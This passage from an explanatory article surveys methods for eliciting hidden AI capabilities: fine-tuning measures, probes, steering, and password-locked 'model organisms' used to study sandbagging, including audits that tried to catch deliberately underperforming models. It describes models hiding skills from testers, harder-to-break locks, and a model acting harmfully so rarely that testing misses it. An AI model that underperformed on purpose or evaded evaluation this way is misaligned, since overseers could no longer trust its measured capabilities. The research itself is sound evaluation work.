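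Dividing EDL by the number of trained parameters doesn't remove these difficulties. Donoway and colleagues find that small adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning once they have to store more than a certain number of bits per parameter. This threshold is about 0.01 to 0.1 for eliciting and above 1 for teaching. But a lower threshold doesn't always mean the task needs fewer parameters. A task that takes 9 bits at a threshold of 0.1 needs about 90 parameters, and so does one that takes 91 bits at a threshold of 1, so the tester has to measure the information as well as the number of parameters.

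A low number of bits per parameter also doesn't prove that the training only elicited an existing capability. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 facts, including random 13-digit numbers that it can't have known. Although the material was entirely new, the larger adapters stored only about 0.17 bits per parameter because they had far more parameters than they needed. To find the threshold, a tester has to keep shrinking the adapter until performance drops.

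Even perfect measurements might not sharply separate eliciting a capability from teaching it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say there seems to be no principled way to choose the program length and score at which adaptation counts as superficial, so they report the whole curve instead. The experiments that taught a related skill first also suggest a continuum, since a model could have more or less of the background a task needs. The difference between "revealing" the cipher and "teaching" it may therefore be one of degree. It is more accurate to say how many bits away the model was from decoding the messages, such as 10 or 10,000, using a particular training method.

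The clear cases still matter. The 13-parameter result would be very hard to explain as teaching, and the memorised random numbers can't have been latent. For a developer assessing misuse, knowing how much fine-tuning had to add is more useful than knowing whether it revealed or taught the capability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest judging the risk of publishing a model's weights by how much they shorten the program needed for a dangerous task. They can't yet measure this directly, because that would require knowing the shortest program that does the task without any model.

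### A procedure with controls

The cipher shows how a tester might put these methods together.

1. **Remove the effects of format.** State the required answer format in the prompt, and score only the decoded text. Measure the starting score with this prompt, because a poor prompt makes the improvement from training look larger than it is.

2. **Vary the amount of training.** Train separate copies on, for example, 5, 20, 100 and 1,000 solved messages, using the same algorithm and settings. Then vary the number of trained parameters, choosing them at random. Repeat each run with several random seeds, since the order of the examples affects EDL.

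3. **Calculate EDL.** Record the loss on each example before the model trains on it, and test the final model on new messages. Shuffle the labels and repeat the training as a check. If EDL stays well above zero, something other than the cipher is helping the model predict the labels, such as a common format.

4. **Use control models.** Give the same training to a model that is as similar as possible but is known to lack the skill, such as one whose developers removed all material about ciphers from its training data. A copy with random weights is a weaker control. If possible, include a model that is known to have the skill but not to show it, to check that the method can detect such a case.

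5. **Use control tasks.** Train the original model on a newly invented cipher with the same message lengths, answer format and apparent difficulty. If it learns the new cipher just as quickly, it may simply be good at learning ciphers.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model learns the cipher from very little training, but the control model and the invented cipher need much more | The model could already do most of the task |
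| The control model learns the cipher just as quickly | The training taught the skill, or both models had the necessary background |
| The model learns the invented cipher just as quickly | The model is a fast learner, and may have known nothing about this particular cipher |
| The model needs a lot of training for both ciphers | The training probably taught the skill, unless a better training method would have needed much less |

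## Looking for the capability inside the model

A tester who has a model's weights can examine its internal activity as well as its replies. Even if the model has never decoded the cipher, finding some of the internal features that would produce the decoding might be evidence that it can.

### Reading the activity and changing it

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a hidden state. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. The tester trains the probe on hidden states with known labels and leaves the model unchanged. If the probe does well on new examples, the hidden states contain information about the property.

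A probe shows what a tester can read from the hidden state. To see how the hidden state affects the output, the tester can use an intervention, which changes the hidden state while the model is running. For example, to push a model towards "blue", a tester might take the average hidden state for blue inputs, subtract the average for red ones, and add the difference to the hidden state for some other input.

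### A capability that ordinary prompts missed

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues used interventions to test whether a model can have a capability before ordinary prompts bring it out. They trained a small diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked it for small blue circles, which were not in its training data. A separate network judged the images.

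Researchers tested copies of an image-generating model saved at different points in five training runs. With ordinary inputs, some runs reached almost 100 per cent accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never succeeded. When the researchers added or subtracted the model's internal components for concepts such as "blue", it consistently produced the right images from about 6,000 steps.

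The same intervention failed on earlier copies of the model, so it wasn't simply supplying the blue. The model must have learned something by 6,000 steps that let it combine "small" with "blue". In another test, the researchers took the part of the finished model that processes the description and put it into earlier copies, which also began to succeed at about 6,000 steps. This suggests that later training mainly connected the description to an ability the model already had, although the transplanted part had itself received some of that later training.

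In the experiment with circles, exaggerating the colour in the input worked from about the same point in training as intervening inside the model, so the experiment doesn't show that internal access was necessary. An experiment with photographs of faces comes closer to showing this. After two million training steps, ordinary inputs still failed to produce women in hats, a combination missing from the training images, but an intervention succeeded. Because most of their evidence comes from toy images, Park and colleagues only hypothesise that generative models in general have such hidden capabilities.

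### What probes recover and what models state

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used probes to study what language models represent about a user's request before they reply. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, as booking a flight would. They trained a probe for each label on 1,600 requests and tested the probes on 920 others. They also gave the models definitions and four worked examples and asked them to state the labels.

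| Llama 3.1 8B: share of requests labelled correctly | Probes | Model's stated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 97.3% | 78.8% |
| Needs processing | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Changes something | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| All three labels | 94.0% | 68.0% |

The other three models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 25 to 38 percentage points on all three labels together. The probes may have done better partly because they learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models saw only four. Classifiers trained on the wording of the same requests, with nothing from the tested models, got all three labels right 83 to 86 per cent of the time. Training on more examples could therefore explain up to 18 points of Llama's 26-point gap without any hidden knowledge in the model.

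The probes' advantage over these text-only classifiers is better evidence that the hidden states contribute something. The advantage was 8 points for Llama on the main test and 22 points on requests with misleading wording. One of these requests gave the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock", then asked for that number. The title suggests a need to check live stock, but the answer is in the request. The probes still got all three labels right on only 60 per cent of these requests. Choo and colleagues add that other prompts might get better answers from the models, and that they didn't test whether the models use the information in their hidden states when they choose tools.

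### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe is a trained model, so it may have learned the task instead of finding the answer in the hidden state. Suppose the cipher replaces each letter with another, and the hidden state records only which enciphered letter is at each position. A linear probe trained on solved messages could learn which plain letter each enciphered letter stands for. It could then decode almost any new message, using the language model only to tell the 26 letters apart.

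Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model has learned or what the probe has memorised. They studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so every "dog" might get label 12. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

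| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with its middle layer cut from 1,000 units to 10 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do almost equally well on the real task. But the full-sized network can also learn arbitrary labels for most words, so its 97.3 per cent is much weaker evidence about the language model. In the cipher example, the control could be a second, randomly chosen substitution. The probe would learn it just as easily, so its selectivity would be about zero.

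*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the inner workings of models, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) is more critical of control tasks, noting that a lookup table of the training words would do as well on them as any probe. Control tasks also remove the ambiguity of real language, in which "run" can be a noun or a verb. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify individual words.

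Another safeguard is to test the probe on material its training couldn't have covered. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inside-Out* with factual questions, such as who wrote a book, making sure that no person or thing in the training questions appeared in the test questions. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in any of the 1,000 samples.

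This is good evidence that the models store some facts that repeated sampling misses. But recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and the researchers had to make sure that every list the probe ranked included a correct answer. Even then, the probe ranked a correct answer first for only 32 per cent of questions.

Results also depend on what the probe predicts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 points over the best text-only method. For predictions of whether the model would refuse or make something up, the improvement was 7 points. The paper's explanation is that refusal is determined inside the model, so its hidden states must reflect it, whereas correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent.

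### When the answer is nearly in the output

Some apparently hidden knowledge is visible in the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time and scored 50 per cent, because half of the conclusions did follow.

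A probe could nevertheless tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Given one of each, it scored the valid one higher 96 per cent of the time, including for types of argument missing from its training. The model's own score for "yes" was always higher than its score for "no", but the gap was larger for the valid conclusion 89 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold for "yes" by a fixed amount increased accuracy to 81 per cent. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly by removing the bias towards "yes".

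The probe succeeded partly because of how plausible the conclusions sounded. Without the premises, a probe still ranked the valid conclusion above the invalid one 82 per cent of the time. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the figure was 59 per cent without the premises and 92 per cent with them. The model was therefore doing some logical inference, but results on the easier cases overstate how much.

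Villuri and colleagues use the comparison between the probe and the output scores to distinguish three explanations for failure:

- **A badly set threshold:** the output scores rank the answers well, but the model always gives the same one. Adjusting the threshold should help.
- **Concealed information:** the probe does well, but the output scores do not. Recovering the answer requires access to the hidden states.
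- **No detectable information:** neither does well, so the probe gives no reason to think the model has worked out the answer.

The third applied when they asked the same model to track an ant's position over four to six moves, where both measures were close to chance. But that result covers only answers given immediately. On the logic task, letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90 per cent, possibly because the written steps allowed further computation. So a probe that finds nothing before the model starts to reason can't rule out that the model will succeed afterwards.

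The information in the hidden states may also be too imprecise for the task. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) recovered the sizes of numbers from hidden states with an error of about 2.3 per cent, although models made mistakes on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. Those two numbers differ by less than 2 per cent, so an estimate with that error wouldn't reliably show which is larger.

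### Present, used and performed

People who say that a model "has it inside" may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Cipher example |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe succeeds on new material and does better than text-only classifiers and control tasks | A probe can tell correct decodings from equally plausible wrong ones |
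| The model uses the information | Changing it alters the output as predicted, and a random change of the same size does not | Changing the internal record of one plain letter changes that letter in the reply |
| The model can perform the task | The model reliably succeeds under stated conditions | The model decodes at least 90 of 100 new messages |

A model can contain information without using it. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a probe that estimates a problem's difficulty from the hidden states of reasoning models. The researchers changed the hidden states enough to alter the probe's estimate, but the length of the models' reasoning didn't change. A stronger intervention might have had an effect, or the models may use the information for something else. Still, the probe's success alone didn't show that this information governed how long the models reasoned.

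A model may also fail at a whole task even though it uses the right information or can carry out the right steps. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained to reason at length. The researchers identified 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step for each model, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that step when added to its hidden state. The base model then wrote the solutions, while the reasoning model determined which vector to add and when.

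For four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed about 76 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model. On GSM8K, it raised the largest base model's accuracy from 69.5 to 95.5 per cent, compared with 97.2 for its reasoning version. Steering affected only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. With random vectors of the same size instead, the two models tested did worse than with no steering. For models trained on another model's solutions, steering closed only 11 per cent of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, whereas training on another model's solutions teaches new ones. They acknowledge that better vectors might have closed more of the gap for the second group.

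The base models had a lot of help, though. At every token, the method compared the base model's choice with the reasoning model's and added a vector only where they differed. The vectors also had to be trained. Fifteen vectors for a model with 1,536 numbers in each hidden state contain about 23,000 trained numbers, far more than the 13 that were enough to improve another model on GSM8K. The poor results for the second group suggest that such vectors can't teach just any skill. Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence that the base models could carry out many of the steps than that they could solve the problems without guidance.

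### How far structure can replace behaviour

We can call an unbroken glass fragile because people have broken many similar glasses and know how the material's structure lets cracks spread. That known connection with breaking makes the structure evidence of fragility. A probe that finds letter identities inside a model has found something needed to decode the cipher, but many models that can't decode it would have it too.

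A tester would need to know the whole mechanism, from reading the enciphered letters to writing the plain ones, to infer from structure alone that a model can decode. The tester would also need evidence that the same mechanism produces successful decoding in other models, and that the model lacks nothing else it needs. Inferring a capability this way would be most useful for tasks too dangerous to run, but none of these experiments comes close to allowing it for a skill as complex as designing a weapon.

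A partial mechanism can still help a tester decide where to look. Villuri and colleagues predicted from the bias towards "yes" that worked examples would help by shifting the threshold, while leaving the ranking of the conclusions largely unchanged. Running the model with worked examples mostly confirmed this. In the experiment with circles, the intervention itself produced the missing images. In both cases, the internal evidence became convincing when it led to conditions under which the model succeeded.

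## Checking elicitation methods on capabilities known to be there

Suppose a tester has tried prompts, repeated sampling, fine-tuning and changes to the hidden states, and the model still hasn't decoded the cipher. The tester needs to know how often those methods miss a skill that the model has. Ordinary tests can't show this, so researchers start with a model known to have a skill. They train it to show the skill only when the prompt contains a password, then try to bring the skill out without the password. They call such models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

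This calibrates a method much as a known weight calibrates a scale. If a method brings out 8 of 10 planted skills, its estimated sensitivity is 80 per cent for skills hidden in that way. The password also shows how much there was to find, so researchers can score partial success:

share of the gap recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a locked model decodes 5 messages in 100 without the password and 85 with it, a method that raises the score to 65 without the password has recovered 60 of the 80 points, or 75 per cent of the gap. Whether that counts as finding the skill depends on the threshold researchers set. They also need to include models with no hidden skill, because a tester who flagged every model would have perfect sensitivity but couldn't distinguish models that have a hidden skill from those that don't.

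### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when a password was present and a much weaker one when it was not. The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and general knowledge. They used separate problems for locking, elicitation and scoring, so a model couldn't score well by memorising the demonstrations.

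Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked with very little data. On the tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer gives the model less information than a full solution. The exception among the long-answer tasks was explaining mistakes in code, where training on reference explanations never reached the score with the password. Training on the strong model's own explanations came close, so the model had the skill, but the reference explanations were a poor way to elicit it.

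Unlocking also extended to kinds of problems that were not in the demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations of a single kind of problem and tested them on the other kinds. In mathematics, this worked as well as using demonstrations of every kind. It usually worked even when each kind of problem had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject and the locks with several passwords were weaker to begin with.

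Results were worse when the demonstrations were often wrong. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but scored lower than they did with the password, no matter how many answers they were trained on. This limit matters for dangerous skills that no available demonstrator has. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for weapons and hacking skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They say their result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from such a test.

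Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. In one version, the locked model produced 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden skill at programming and at explaining mistakes. It recovered much less of the skill at mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem, so there were few successes to reward. Starting with some mediocre demonstrations often helped.

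In a control experiment, fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks, even though those answers did not demonstrate the stronger skill. Some of the unlocking must therefore come from training disturbing the lock, regardless of what the answers contain. Greenblatt and colleagues think this explains only a small part of their results.

### Harder locks and a disputed ranking

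In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit-breaking, further training that changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers when the password is missing. They compared several elicitation methods on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Prompting included worked examples and prefilled answers, in which the tester writes the opening words of the model's reply.

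On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill in both the ordinary locked models and the circuit-broken ones, but steering (adding a vector to the hidden state) did not. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered it in the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues rank fine-tuning first, prompting second and steering last, and report that combinations tend to do better than single methods.

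Later work has changed both the top and bottom of the ranking. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that earlier attempts at steering failed because they added a fixed amount to the hidden state in some direction. Grafting instead sets the hidden state's position along that direction to the value it has when the model is unlocked. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61 per cent of the way from locked to unlocked, and then rose sharply. A smaller shift would therefore seem to have no effect.

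Grafting recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap on eleven password-locked models answering multiple-choice questions. It also recovered 94 and 99 per cent on two of the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, and 44 per cent on a third. However, Le and colleagues measured the unlocked value with the password in the prompt, so these figures don't show how often the method would work for a tester who lacks the password. Without the password, grafting recovered about 28 per cent. Fine-tuning without the password recovered 90 to 103 per cent on the same eleven models, and adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3 per cent.

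An average can hide runs that recovered very little of a skill. Three grafting runs on a locked model with 14 billion weights recovered an average of 98 per cent. In a separate experiment with the same size of model and the same question set, five runs recovered 8, 10, 67, 98 and 101 per cent. These average 57 per cent, but only two of the five runs met a 90 per cent threshold for finding the skill.

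Grafting failed on a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built themselves, recovering −11 per cent of the gap. Fine-tuning recovered no more than 19 per cent on that model, even though Hofstätter and colleagues had found it effective on theirs, so circuit-broken models vary in how hard they are to elicit. The measured recovery also depended on the scoring method. On a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, grafting seemed to recover 89 per cent when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery counting only coherent answers was 35 per cent.

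### Switching off attention heads

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that needs no password. Attention heads are the components of a language model that carry information from one token to another. The researchers recorded the activity of every head while a model answered 400 questions honestly, and again while a prompt encouraged it to answer wrongly. They linked the heads whose activity varied together and sorted them into groups. In all 16 combinations of four models and four sorting methods, heads had fewer links within their own group when the model was underperforming.

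They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. For Mistral-24B, this raised MMLU accuracy under the sandbagging prompt from 24 to 53 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads resulted in 22 per cent. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 27 to 65 per cent. Across all four models, honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points.

An honest condition is harder to obtain without the password for models with trained locks. Niyigaba and colleagues substituted the locked model with a prefilled answer, because prefilling already restores part of the skill. They tested this substitute on four Mistral-based models from *The Elicitation Game*.

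| Accuracy after elicitation | Locked, base | Locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
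| Switching off the selected heads | 57.6% | 51.4% | 61.1% | 36.8% |
| Training small changes to the selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the ordinary locked models, both kinds of prompting beat fine-tuning by a wide margin, which contradicts the ranking from *The Elicitation Game*. This is likely because Niyigaba and colleagues trained on demonstrations from MMLU, and on only four of them in their main experiments, whereas earlier studies trained on more examples or on examples of the task itself. Fine-tuning results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points between runs on the first model. Switching off heads did about as well as the better kind of prompting on three of the models and clearly better on the fourth. Niyigaba and colleagues don't give the scores with the password, so we can't tell from this table how much of each gap remained.

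### An audit that included innocent models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) measured how often testers wrongly suspect a model of hiding capabilities, which the experiments above did not. In this exercise, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, the auditors, had to identify these models without being told how many there were or how the first team had trained them. The other three models were benign, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might attract suspicion.

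The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using linear probes for deception. They then had 80 more person-hours in which they could also train the models. After each phase, they estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Auditors' probability before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
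| Oak | Underperformed on a hacking task | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors were wrong about four of the five models. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They rightly suspected Oak, but were most confident that it was underperforming on a reasoning benchmark, where it wasn't. Yew was a small, ordinary model padded with layers that did nothing, and the auditors suspected it because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. The auditors probably exaggerated some of their probabilities, since the rules required them to assign at least 90 per cent to a sandbagging model to win. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the auditors did better, catching one of the two sandbagging models and accusing none of the three benign ones.

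Prompting didn't help much in the final game. Cedar improved less with new prompts than some benign models did, and unrelated prompts sometimes raised scores as much as sensible ones. The probes pointed to Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

The most useful method was fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the task being tested, which exposed Cedar in the second phase. The auditors ran out of time before they could try it on the hacking task. When Taylor and colleagues tried it on that task after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, which would probably have convinced the auditors. A method used by skilled people can therefore be much more sensitive than an audit with a deadline.

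The same result shows why a password is an imperfect measure. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, from 28 to 41 per cent, so by the formula the demonstration recovered about 270 per cent of the gap. The demonstration also took Oak past the 56 per cent that the original model scored before it was locked. The training must have done more than remove the lock, whether by teaching the model something or by bringing out an ability that the original model didn't normally show either.

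Training on one task helped unlock others only when the lock was broad. Training Cedar, which had a broad lock, on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, or 63 per cent of the gap. Oak's lock covered only hacking, so training it on other tasks had almost no effect on its hacking score. When a model hides one narrow skill, testers therefore cannot count on the spread across passwords that Greenblatt and colleagues found.

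Benign models improved too. A single demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points and brought most of the models close to a perfect score at noughts and crosses. The noughts and crosses opponent always replied in the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves, without any skill at the game. Baobab's 10-point gain may have reflected a real ability that ordinary prompts had missed. If so, it would be wrong to treat the gain as evidence of sandbagging, though it did reveal a capability. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train away any underperformance, whatever its cause, before testing a model, instead of first trying to detect it.

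### Sensitivity by method and task

In the table, a skill counts as found if the method recovers at least 90 per cent of the gap. For the auditing games, a skill counts as found if a sandbagging model is rated more than 50 per cent likely to be sandbagging, and a false alarm is a benign model rated above the same threshold.

| Method | Task and models | Sensitivity | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
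| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Programming and mathematics, password-locked | Most of the gap, often from one demonstration | Not measured | Greenblatt and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | The same | Most of the gap in programming, much less in mathematics | Not measured | Greenblatt and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | Multiple choice, password-locked | 11 of 11 | Not measured | Le and colleagues |
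| Random noise in the weights | The same | 0 of 11 | Not measured | Le and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | Multiple choice, circuit-broken | At most 19% of the gap | Not measured | Le and colleagues |
| Transcripts and prompts | Trial auditing game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | Taylor and colleagues |
| Transcripts, prompts and probes | Final auditing game | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | Taylor and colleagues |
| The same, plus fine-tuning | Final auditing game | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | Taylor and colleagues |
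| Fine-tuning on one demonstration, partly after the game | Final auditing game models | 2 of 2 | Gains of 10 points or more on some benign models | Taylor and colleagues |

These samples are small. At the 95 per cent confidence level, finding 11 skills out of 11 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 72 per cent, and finding 2 out of 2 with one as low as 16 per cent. Even these limits are too high, because they assume the cases are independent, but the 11 models come from three families and have the same kind of lock.

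More testing of this kind won't establish how often a method raises a false alarm by crediting a model with a skill it lacks. Measuring that would require models known to lack the skill. When Taylor and colleagues wrote the rules for benign models, they knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability, so they allowed benign models to score at most five points below the originals. Calibration on planted skills therefore tests the detection assumption but not the prior-presence assumption, which researchers make true by planting the skill.

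### From planted capabilities to natural ones

A sensitivity of 90 per cent on planted skills applies to an ordinary model only if its hidden skills are about as easy to find. Greenblatt and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they are. A locked model may follow one simple rule about a password, while a natural failure could depend on the context in complicated ways. They also trained their models to do the task well when unlocked, which may have made the skill easier to find.

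Some evidence suggests that how a skill was hidden affects how hard it is to elicit. In an experiment with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that locks present from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to open as locks added by fine-tuning. Le and colleagues found that a direction taken from models told to underperform recovered about 0 per cent of the gap in models with trained locks. A tester who had calibrated that method on models told to underperform would have badly misjudged the models with trained locks.

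Another limitation is that these studies include only skills that researchers have already seen the model use, either with the password or before it was locked. The auditing game, for example, counted a model as sandbagging only if the password raised its score on some task by at least 10 points. A capability that nothing has ever brought out can't meet that requirement. Ecologists face the same difficulty when they release tagged fish to estimate how many a net misses, because fish that avoid all nets are never tagged. Sensitivity measured on planted skills is therefore probably too high for the capabilities that are hardest to elicit.

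The best reply is that researchers can plant skills in many different ways and ask people to try to defeat the methods. Existing examples include circuit-broken models, narrow locks, and models that learned through reinforcement learning to underperform when a prompt resembled a test. A team trying to beat the auditors will also look for weaknesses that accidental failures might never expose. A tester without the password can't see a planted skill any more easily than a natural one, since somebody else having the password doesn't change the model. If a method found skills behind every kind of lock that clever opponents could build, any skill it missed would have to be hidden in a way none of them had thought of.

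This reply deals well with the worry about depending on one kind of training, but it is weakened by the fact that methods have so far often scored lower as the locks became more varied. Grafting worked on models that had learned through reinforcement learning to underperform on multiple-choice questions, but it failed in three of four runs when a model learned to do so while writing freely. Circuit-breaking and Oak's narrow lock each defeated a method that had worked on easier models. Taylor and colleagues add that real sandbagging could be easier to catch than theirs if the model reasons about it in writing, or harder if the model adapts to the tester's methods.

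Researchers could also test elicitation methods on capabilities that nobody hid on purpose. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have sometimes elicited a model's latent capabilities long after its release. Researchers could apply only the methods available when such a model was released and count how many of those capabilities they find. The results wouldn't depend on training a model to hide its skills, although the test would cover only skills that were eventually elicited. Greenblatt and colleagues say that few such cases are known. They also think their own results are less informative about these unintentional failures than about sandbagging, because good answers may be less salient in a model that wasn't trained to give them. A tester who suspects only an awkward prompt should therefore expect to need more demonstrations than were needed for models trained to hide their skills.

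## What a failed search shows

A tester who knows how often a method misses a skill can estimate how strongly a failed search suggests that the model lacks it. The simplest case is repeated sampling, in which the tester draws many replies under fixed conditions and none succeeds.

### Zero successes in 300

If each reply independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n replies fail is (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 1 per cent, 300 replies would all fail about 5 per cent of the time. A tester who sees no successes in 300 replies can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate under those conditions is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of replies approximates this limit, so no successes in 3,000 replies would lower it to 0.1 per cent.

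Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, asked three chatbots for short stories and practical advice, and counted how often something without a real cause solved the problem, such as divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence. None of the 300 replies contained such a solution. Shigemura gives the range of compatible rates as 0 to 1.2 per cent, which extends slightly past the limit above because it is a two-sided interval. But when asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models produced them in 75 of 90 trials.

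These results are consistent, because the 1.2 per cent is an upper bound on the propensity to produce this content in response to ordinary requests. The rate under direct requests was 83 per cent, and no number of ordinary requests would have revealed it.

The follow-up was exploratory. Shigemura did not preregister it, tallied the trials afterwards, and asked the models to list examples, which is a different task from ending a story with one. Still, it takes little evidence to show that a chatbot can describe divine intervention. Shigemura's view that the models "suppress" such content is less well supported, since advice about a missed deadline would rarely include miracles even without suppression.

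The 300 replies also came from only 20 tasks, each repeated five times on three models. The sample is therefore closer to 20 than to 300 for estimating what share of other tasks would bring out the content, and 0 in 20 is compatible with a rate of up to 14 per cent.

Even a real limit of 1 per cent may not be low enough. It allows up to 10,000 occurrences in a million uses, and a tester would need about three million trials without an occurrence to bring the limit down to one in a million. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes how a model could exploit this by taking a harmful action so rarely that it never appears in testing but happens a few times in a large deployment. Anthropic therefore tests whether its models can act at very low rates when told to.

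### From a failed test to a probability

To work out how likely it is that the model has the capability after all, a tester needs the test's sensitivity and a prior, which is the probability the tester gave the capability before the test. Suppose the prior for decoding the cipher is 30 per cent, and the test never passes a model that lacks the skill. Among 1,000 such models, 300 have the skill and 700 don't. A test with 90 per cent sensitivity misses 30 of the 300, so 730 models fail, and 30 of those, or about 4 per cent, have the skill. If the sensitivity is only 50 per cent, 150 of the 850 models that fail have it, or about 18 per cent. In general:

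probability after a failure = prior × (1 − sensitivity) / [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior)]

Further failures quickly lower the probability that the model has the capability if the tests are independent, meaning that a miss by one test doesn't make a miss by another more likely. Tests often aren't independent. For example, ten rewordings of a prompt may all trigger the same refusal.

| Failed tests, starting from a prior of 30% | Probability that the model has the skill |
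|---|---|
| One test with 90% sensitivity | 4% |
| One test with 50% sensitivity | 18% |
| Ten independent tests with 50% sensitivity each | 0.04% |
| Ten tests with 50% sensitivity each, all of which miss the same models | 18% |
| Ten tests with 50% sensitivity each, which all miss the same 10% of capable models but are otherwise independent | 4% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. Running a thousand more tests of the same kind wouldn't bring the probability below 4 per cent, because they would all miss that tenth of the capable models. A tester with time for one more test should choose one that, if it failed, would probably do so for different reasons.

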